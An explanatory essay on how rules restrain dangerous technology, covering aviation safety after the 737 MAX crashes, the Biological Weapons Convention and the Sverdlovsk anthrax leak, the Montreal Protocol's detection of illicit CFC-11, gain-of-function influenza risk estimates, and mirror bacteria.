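Flying has become much safer during decades of competition between Boeing and Airbus and among airlines, which suggests that rivalry alone does not make aircraft unsafe. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, about 39 times lower, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights. American airlines also continued to become safer after 1978, when Congress allowed them to compete on fares and routes.

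Better engines, instruments and weather forecasts account for some of this improvement, but the industry also has unusual arrangements for learning from failure. Under Annex 13 of the international convention on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens investigates it, and other countries can take part. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737* describes how the bureau joined the Indonesian inquiry. Investigators publish what they learn, so Airbus can learn from a fatal Boeing crash and correct the same weakness in its own aircraft. Regulators can then order every operator of an aircraft to make the same repair, so no airline can save money by delaying it. These arrangements work best after an accident, since before one they depend on what the manufacturer tells the regulator.

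Financial pressure may still matter within a safe industry. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Peter Madsen's *Perils and Profits* (2013), however, found that accidents and lesser incidents were most likely at airlines whose profits were close to their targets, rather than at those doing worst. One possible reason is that a manager who can reach a target by slightly cutting safety spending has more to gain from the cut than one who will miss the target anyway.

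Both studies concern airlines, so they can't show how a manufacturer behaves. Rose's finding also fits Boeing poorly, because Boeing was making large profits when it designed the MAX. Madsen's finding fits better, since managers who had to meet a schedule and a training target had reasons to economize even at a profitable company.

The risk of liability should have discouraged Boeing from avoiding simulator training. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion, about 49 times the most it could have owed Southwest under the simulator clause. In the models of racing, one company's disaster also ruins its rivals, but Boeing bore much of the financial loss from the crashes itself. Even so, a manager who considered only these two sums would have expected to save money by avoiding the training if he thought that doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about two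 percentage points. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would cope, so the threat of a huge loss gave its managers little reason to change their plans.

That assumption could have been tested before the MAX carried any passengers. A Boeing simulator result from 2012 gave reason to doubt it, and an independent examiner with access to the result could have demanded a two-sensor design. Commercial pressure affected which safeguards Boeing specified and what it disclosed, but the engineering knowledge already existed. When Boeing corrected MCAS, it used a second sensor that was already on every aircraft.

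## Two treaties: biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

Aircraft makers answer to regulators who can ground a fleet, but states have no such authority above them. A common rule for states therefore has to be a treaty, which a government can refuse to join, or join and then break in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, countries have almost entirely stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light.

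### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, describes it as the first treaty to abolish an entire category of weapons. Its parties may not make or keep germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that they can't justify for medicine, defence against disease or another peaceful use. They had nine months to destroy any banned stocks they already held.

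The Convention does not require its parties to declare which germs they keep or which laboratories work on them. It does not restrict research, partly because work on a defence can look the same as work on a weapon. The parties have also not agreed how much of a germ is too much. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but it has to supply the evidence, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action. During the negotiations, some states proposed that the five give up the veto at least for investigations, and others refused.

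Goldblat explains that negotiators accepted such a weak arrangement because they thought biological weapons were too unpredictable to be much use in battle, so a country that cheated would gain little. They considered chemical weapons more useful, so they would not ban them without thorough inspections. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and decided to destroy its stockpile whatever other countries did.

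Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth having. In April 1974, two years after signing the treaty, the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that carried out much of the weapons work and eventually employed at least 30,000 people. The Soviet Union told the other parties that it had no biological weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain.

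Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really ended their biological weapons program. This belief was convenient for people who made such weapons themselves. But if Soviet leaders shared it, the lack of inspections both made cheating easy and denied an honest party the proof of its honesty that can decide the outcome of an assurance game.

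### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax mainly infects grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in the bacterium's spores. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, but in March 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of releasing spores from a military laboratory. According to the National Security Archive, press reports had led American analysts to re-examine satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

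The story about meat was believable because anthrax had long been present in the region and livestock had died south of the city. In 1988 Soviet physicians visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard their account and thought it plausible, but wanted more evidence. Meselson had been asking to investigate on site, and he and his colleagues began work there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

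Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. Other estimates of the death toll range from about 105 to a thousand, but Meselson and colleagues thought the government's list might include most or all of the deaths.

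To work out where the victims had been infected, they mapped where 66 of the 77 patients, those whose home and workplace were both known, had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Sixty fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at an army base inside the strip. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day. Fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of April gave that wind direction. Livestock also died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound.

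The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, and the first animals with confirmed anthrax died the next day. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims were along a line that matched the wind direction on one day. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. They could not explain why no recorded victim was younger than 24, though older people may have been more susceptible.

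The cover story also misdirected part of the medical response. Officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and gave antibiotics to patients' households, although people do not catch anthrax from each other. The people in most danger had been downwind on 2 April. Some victims fell ill weeks later, one of them 43 days after the release, so doctors who knew what had happened would have had time to treat many people before symptoms began. From mid-April, officials did vaccinate about 80% of the 59,000 eligible people in the affected district.

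In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. Russia also admitted that year that it had breached the Convention. But the chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee soon expressed doubt about the military explanation. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* reports that Russia still treats the cause as an open question.

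The cause of the release is much less certain than its place and date. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and that the machines then ran for several hours. The article cites a single source for this. The best-known version comes from Alibek, who did not work at Compound 19 and heard the story from others. He dated the mistake to the last Friday in March, three days before the date that the wind and the reserve classes point to. Meselson and colleagues wrote that the cause "remains to be learned". The filter story is therefore plausible but second-hand.

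If the story is true, the staff failed to maintain a working safeguard, as has also happened in civilian laboratories. A new filter would have protected the people of Sverdlovsk from this accident, but only ending the programme could also have protected anyone the Soviet army might have attacked with the weapons.

### Accusations that nobody could settle

The United States was right about Sverdlovsk but had to wait more than a decade for proof. In 1981 it also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for aircraft to spray over villages in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Witnesses described a yellow material, which became known as yellow rain. Scientists later found that much of it was wild honeybee droppings, and several laboratories failed to confirm the early reports of toxins. Goldblat points out that the Convention provides no impartial body that could clear a wrongly suspected state.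 Inspections would have helped expose the cheating at Sverdlovsk and test the claims about yellow rain.

Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss violations and might expose military and business secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in efforts to strengthen the Convention in the 1990s, think rapid progress is unlikely in the current international climate. The only formal complaint to the Security Council came in 2022, when Russia claimed that the United States was running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia requested.

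Inspecting for biological weapons would have been harder than counting missiles, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar equipment and a small stock of germs can grow into a large one. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts evaded questions, but the experts still left more convinced that the programme was offensive. Regular inspections might have missed a small secret laboratory, but an organization with tens of thousands of employees would have been much harder to hide.

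The Convention had some value. *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 187 parties, and most of them have never faced a serious accusation. But many of those governments may never have wanted the weapons, so their clean records are weak evidence of what the treaty achieved. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which did want them.

### Why the ozone treaty had to stop production

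Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. They hardly react with anything near the ground, which makes them safe to handle but also lets them survive long enough to reach the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone to absorb it, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

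Protecting the ozone layer depended on ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because containment measures such as better seals and recycling could slow only some of the leaks. A spray can works by releasing its gas, and refrigerators and foam leak for years. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* explains that the gases last for decades to centuries in the air, and that old equipment holds a "bank" of CFCs that keeps escaping after production ends. In 2008 the bank of CFC-11, a gas used mostly in foam, was about 1.4 million tonnes.

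Twenty-four countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later revisions required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in developing countries. The treaty allows a few exceptions, most importantly for CFCs that a factory uses up entirely as raw material for other chemicals.

### Making it costly to stay out

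The economist Scott Barrett, who has written extensively on why countries joined the Protocol, stresses in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that it bans trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between parties and non-parties. Without the ban, a factory could move to a country outside the treaty and sell its goods back to members, which economists call leakage. Members had a reason to enforce the ban, because it would protect their own industries from that competition. According to Barrett, they never had to enforce it. Negotiators had also planned to ban trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them, but experts found this impracticable.

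Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present a simple version of a model that Barrett published in 2016. The example uses invented numbers and has 11 countries. A country loses 10 units by giving up CFCs, but the resulting protection of the ozone layer gives every country, including itself, 2 units. When a trade ban stops two countries from trading with each other, each loses 2 units. The example leaves out leakage for simplicity.

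| Other countries in the treaty | No trade ban: join | No trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 | −28 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

Without the ban, staying out always pays 8 units more than joining, so nobody joins, although all 11 would be better off if everyone did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, joining is worse when few others have joined and better when more than seven have. If *N* is the number of countries, *c* the cost of giving up CFCs, *b* the benefit of one country's cut to each country, and *g* the loss of trade with one country, joining pays once the number of other members is above

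(*N* − 1)/2 + (*c* − *b*)/(2*g*).

The trade ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which joining is each country's best choice only after enough others have joined. A treaty with the same ban but few members could have failed completely. The Protocol's negotiators guarded against a weak start by requiring at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together used two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals, before it took effect. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts 46 countries in the first group to ratify, including the major producers. Every country had joined by 2009.

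Poorer countries also got more time to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their extra costs of giving up CFCs. Richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. India had planned to produce more CFCs and at first refused to join the treaty. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined in 1992, as its possible export market was shrinking and the fund was offering to pay. Since the shrinking market and the offer of money came at the same time, India's decision can't show which mattered more.

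Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, reports that some negotiators saw the trade ban mainly as a way to recruit members, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving abroad. The ban was easier to defend because a country outside the treaty could avoid it by submitting data showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

In the 1990s, Russia could not meet its deadline under the ozone treaty. *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (1996) describes it as the only producer of the chemicals in its region and the main supplier to at least 20 countries. In 1995 the other parties overruled Russia's objections and restricted its exports of the chemicals. They also supported financial help, because Russia's difficulty was partly a lack of money. Foreign donors later paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

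### How scientists caught unreported production

By 2010 all countries had reported that they had stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses. Scientists could check these reports by measuring the air, without permission to enter a factory. CFC-11 has no natural source, so without new production its concentration should fall steadily as less leaks from old foam and equipment and the upper atmosphere destroys what is already in the air.

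Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. They calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to about 67,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

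Montzka and colleagues tested innocent explanations for the slower fall. Their simulations suggested that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But such changes could not explain why the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which indicated a new source in the north. After 2012, autumn air that carried industrial pollutants from eastern Asia to an observatory in Hawaii also began to contain extra CFC-11. Demolishing old buildings could release gas from their foam, but to explain the results, the bank would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

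To locate the source, researchers needed stations closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations recorded brief spikes when polluted air passed over, and these grew after 2012. The researchers used weather models to trace the air back to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. This increase was about 40 to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

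Nobody has fully accounted for the rest. An article from The Conversation (2019) recommended more monitoring stations because existing networks had gaps in their coverage of regional emissions. The measurements also could not trace the emissions to a particular factory or industry. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions that journalists and an environmental group had earlier found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants.

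By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. The violation had lasted at least five years before scientists reported it in 2018, but emissions fell within about a year of the report. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018 would total 78,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the world's emissions in the peak year in the late 1980s. The full damage will be somewhat larger, because some of the new gas is still in foam. Scientists still detected the cheating early enough to keep the damage small, and governments did not have to ban trade with China.

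This success does not extend to every chemical the Protocol covers. Factories may still make some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material, and it is difficult to check that none leaks or goes to other buyers. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which the treaty controls but allows as a raw material. Like the biological convention's exception for peaceful uses, this one lets legal work conceal illegal work, but gas escaping from a chemical plant, unlike secret weapons research, eventually shows up in the air.

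In their 2022 assessment, the scientists who advise the Protocol's parties reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. If countries keep to the treaty, the scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

### Why one treaty was easier to keep

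| | Biological weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Hard, because the work can take place indoors and resembles medical research | Easier, because the gas spreads through the air and anyone with the instruments can measure it |
| Substitutes | Other weapons, which Soviet leaders did not treat as replacements | Chemicals and methods that did much the same job, usually at a modest cost |
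| Penalty | A complaint to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto | Loss of trade and, for poorer countries, of financial help |
| Military value | Low according to the negotiators, but high enough for the Soviet Union to cheat | Very little |

The two treaties differ in all four respects, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, provides a little more evidence. It shows that verification achieves little if a country loses nothing by breaking its promise. Governments could estimate each other's emissions reasonably well, and the gases had little to do with weapons, but the substitutes for coal and oil were expensive and the penalties were weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but Barrett points out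 that it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to take part in that period. In 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its target, which its government had given up on meeting.

Trade penalties would also have been difficult to use against the Soviet biological weapons programme. A trade ban works best when the violator wants to sell the banned product. The Soviet army did not export anthrax, so other countries would have had to restrict unrelated trade, at some cost to themselves, based on evidence that the Soviet Union denied. Military secrecy made that evidence hard to obtain. It also made cheating worthwhile, because a hidden weapon might give an advantage that a known one would not.

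### Did the substitutes do the work?

Those who mainly credit engineering can reply that the ozone treaty was easy to agree on because chemists could replace CFCs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several conditions that made agreement easier, including reasonable substitutes and strong scientific consensus. Most countries also expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and for some influential states this was true even if they acted alone. On this view, the treaty mainly committed countries to what they would soon have done anyway.

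The history of DuPont, the American company that produced the most CFCs, supports a different account. DuPont began looking for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes cost more to make, and customers had no reason to pay extra for them. In 1986, with international talks under way, the company resumed the research and endorsed a global limit. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Barrett notes that the companies that produced CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty created a market for these replacements while closing the market for CFCs.

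This argument holds even though DuPont acted out of self-interest. A company that can profit from a safer product will still hesitate to develop it if its rivals can go on selling the cheaper, dangerous one. A common rule removed that risk. The Kyoto Protocol's troubles suggest that the rule would have been much harder to agree on if chemists had known of no promising replacement. Agreement was also somewhat harder to reach than it now appears. The change proved cheap, but the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre notes that when the talks began, both the extent of the damage and the cost of preventing it were uncertain.

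The CFC-11 violation happened even though, by 2012, foam makers had been able to buy substitutes for many years. If the investigators who visited Chinese foam makers were right, some of these companies used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The substitutes made it affordable to obey the ban, but some manufacturers still would not comply unless a government enforced it.

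## Influenza experiments and mirror bacteria: whether to do the research at all

Foam makers who gave up CFC-11 could buy another chemical that did the same job. Some biologists say they have no such alternative, because they need to study the dangerous organism itself. If they are right, governments must either trust the laboratory's containment or go without the research. Scientists have argued since 2011 about whether laboratories are safe enough for experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily. Since 2024 they have also debated mirror bacteria. Nobody has made these yet, and some of the people best placed to do so now want to rule it out.

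### Ferrets and a year-long pause

In the early 2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how two laboratories independently looked for genetic changes that would let the virus spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for those changes in nature. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other. By 2011 both had made viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. People call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a germ a new ability.

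The US government's biosecurity advisers asked both groups to delay publication, fearing that someone could use the details to make a weapon. In January 2012 the leaders of the two studies and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause and ended it after a year, when they judged that some countries had met the conditions for resuming.

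The government moved more slowly. Its advisers approved a proposed oversight system in June 2007, but according to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, no policy followed until the H5N1 papers forced the government to act almost five years later. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause affected 18 of the more than 250 NIH-funded projects on these viruses.

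### How viruses have left laboratories

Within a year of the SARS epidemic's end in July 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in three places. In Singapore, a student caught it from a contaminated sample of another virus. In Taiwan, a researcher caught it while cleaning up a spill in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. In Beijing, the infection spread outside the laboratory, nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died.

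American laboratories have to report accidents with "select agents", the germs and toxins the government considers most dangerous. From 2004 to 2010 they reported 11 infections among their workers. Four happened at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, and none of the 11 involved a virus. The true number of infections is probably higher, because many laboratories don't routinely test healthy staff. Smaller incidents were much more common. ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen* quotes a claim that those involving regulated germs occurred "on average over twice a week".

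In 2014 the CDC, the American public health agency, disclosed three accidents in which its scientists were mistaken about what samples contained. They had let anthrax and Ebola samples leave high-containment laboratories because they thought the germs were dead, and had sent out an influenza sample without knowing that it contained a dangerous bird flu virus. None of these accidents involved broken equipment, unlike the Sverdlovsk release, which people blame on a missing filter. Sealed cabinets could not prevent them because staff let the samples out of the laboratory believing they were harmless.

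### Two estimates 40 million times apart

In December 2014 two American public health researchers used the reported infections to estimate the danger of making a transmissible, deadly influenza virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three quantities:

1. **The chance of an infection.** Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years come to about 0.2% a year for each laboratory.
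2. **The chance that it spreads widely.** Simple models put this between 5% and 60%.
3. **The number of deaths.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion, and the new virus might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

The first two steps give a chance of a pandemic between 0.01% and about 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does the work. Multiplying this by the number of deaths in a pandemic gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year. The upper figure uses the worst assumption at every step. (The article prints the lowest death toll of a pandemic as 2 million, but its own inputs give about 17 million, which is consistent with the expected toll of 2,000.)

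Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), objected that these figures described an average laboratory and ignored the precautions in his own. The American reports recorded no viral infections in about 70,000 worker-years, so he estimated the risk at below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by 10 to account for airtight cabinets, experienced staff and a rule that people handling animals work in pairs. He then lowered it to one in 10 million to account for vaccination and prompt antiviral treatment. By this estimate, his laboratory, with ten workers, could expect less than one infection in a million years.

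He then lowered his estimate of the chance of spread even further. He divided it by 100 because he assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off a hundredth as much virus. He divided by 100 again because quarantine would limit the worker's contacts to a partner or nobody, instead of about 100 people. Finally, he halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
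|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than once in 33 billion years | 40 million |

The two sides therefore disagree more about the chance of spread than about the chance of infection, and the two divisions by 100 explain most of their disagreement about spread. Fouchier also thought the virus would kill fewer people than his critics feared, because mild cases of bird flu often go unrecorded, but he gave no figure of his own.

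In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) argued that Fouchier's reductions in the estimated risk, 10-fold for better equipment and 100-fold for quarantine, were arbitrary. They estimated from clinical studies that drugs and vaccines together would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, far short of 100. They also pointed out that a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not rule out a substantial risk. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is close to their original figure.

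Their most important objection was that quarantine and drugs work only if somebody notices the infection. If Fouchier's measures cut the chance of spread 20,000-fold for infections that staff notice but do nothing for the one in ten they miss, the average reduction is only tenfold, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the missed infections. With his other figures unchanged, the highest estimate then rises from once in 33 billion years to once in about 17 million.

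That would still be very safe, so the dispute also depends on his claim of less than one infection in a million years, which assumes that the virus stays in the room built for it. After the CDC's three accidents, it is hard to believe that the chance of someone taking it out by mistake is anywhere near as low as one in a million a year. The accidents also show why it is risky to multiply together the benefits of cabinets, vaccines and drugs, since a worker in another building would have none of them.

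Fouchier was right that his laboratory was probably safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an impartial assessor should allow for this. But their case for caution would hold even if the true risk were a thousand times lower than they calculated, because the expected toll would still be between 2 and 1,400 deaths per laboratory-year. Few experiments could justify that risk without a large benefit to public health.

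### What the experiments were good for

The ferret studies showed that a few mutations could make H5N1 transmissible between mammals, which some influenza experts had doubted. According to CDC scientists, the agency later sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried mutations the studies had identified. Fouchier also argued that the next influenza pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, since natural ones had occurred about every 30 years. This is a good reason to study influenza, but it justifies a particular experiment only if the experiment makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly.

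Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the influenza experiments would help scientists recognize dangerous viruses. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of dangerous mutations can mislead. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that experts had considered a warning sign. Lipsitch and Inglesby also asked what else the same money could buy, such as better vaccines or more surveillance. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) had already made considering such alternatives an ethical requirement. It cited the Nuremberg Code, the standard for medical research written after the Second World War, which allows experiments that endanger people only if no safer method could provide the benefit.

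Fouchier's defence of his virus's safety also weakened his case for making it. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that he had once called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but now argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among humans. If only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, they reasoned, the research would carry a quarter of the risk they had estimated, and even that would be very high. But three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms, and health officials would not know which ones.

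### From review to a funding ban

The United States lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals individually. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch, two of the main critics, asked for the reviews to be made public, for senior officials to sign off on approvals, and for a common international approach.

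| Date | Restriction | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Researchers paused work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | The scientists who signed |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | US government paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Federally funded projects |
| From December 2017 | Officials reviewed proposals that might create a pandemic virus | Projects seeking federal money |
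| From May 2025 | Executive order suspended funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work | Federally funded projects |
| July 2026 | New policy bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function work | Mainly federally funded projects |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to make a germ more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to vaccines and drugs, or to recreate an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent board reviews borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. The suspension of May 2025 continues until the guidance and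 the new reviewers are in place.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, welcomed the policy and read it as banning work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research.

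The policy relies heavily on researchers to classify their own work. The lead scientist first declares whether a project is dangerous, and funding agencies review the declarations. The board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Boeing's engineers had a similar opportunity to present a new system in a way that attracted less scrutiny. The penalties give scientists a reason to be honest, but people still tend to see more danger in others' experiments than in their own, as Berg noticed around the time of Asilomar.

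The policy is also binding only on institutions that receive US federal funding. Others are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require legislation. During the earlier pause, critics worried that the research might move abroad, as a CFC factory might have moved to a country outside the ozone treaty. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in 2014 that governments usually learned about such experiments in other countries from scientific journals. They also expected the prestige of the work to attract less experienced laboratories. An international rule would require a way to detect these experiments before publication, and no such system exists.

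### Mirror-image life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a person's hands. The hands have the same parts, but a right-handed glove does not fit the left hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each molecule. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" amino acids, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars.

Chemists can make mirror-image forms of the molecules found in living things. Enzymes, which break molecules down by fitting their shape, often can't act on these forms, so a mirror-image drug might last much longer in the body. A mirror bacterium would have all of its proteins, genes and other handed molecules reversed, and it would be able to reproduce. Some synthetic biologists wanted to make one. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a group $3 million to "design,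 construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

In December 2024, several recipients of that grant helped write *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* that warned against the work the grant was originally meant to fund. The article's 38 signatories, including two Nobel laureates, recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the cells would not be extremely dangerous. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article.

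The same feature that makes mirror molecules useful as drugs alarmed the scientists. An immune system recognizes germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium that entered a wound or the lungs. Plants and animals might be equally defenceless. Outside the body, the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would have fewer nutrients available, but the scientists thought a hardy one might still survive and spread, perhaps across whole ecosystems.

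They concluded that no one could rely on physical or biological containment. Physical containment fails when people make mistakes, as the SARS infections show. Biological containment, such as making the cell depend on a laboratory ingredient, might stop an accident, but anyone able to build or alter such a cell might also be able to remove that dependence. HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and a co-author of the warning, as saying that absolute biological containment does not exist. An escaped influenza virus could kill millions, but survivors would gain some immunity, whereas a mirror bacterium that spread through soil and water might be impossible to remove.

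### Appeals, meetings and the first rule

The scientists who had studied the risks of mirror bacteria planned further meetings for 2025, at institutions including the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, so that other scientists could examine their findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making such organisms. Researchers, funders and policymakers also signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Some signatories argued in Think Global Health that self-restraint was not enough and that governments should turn it into lasting policy.

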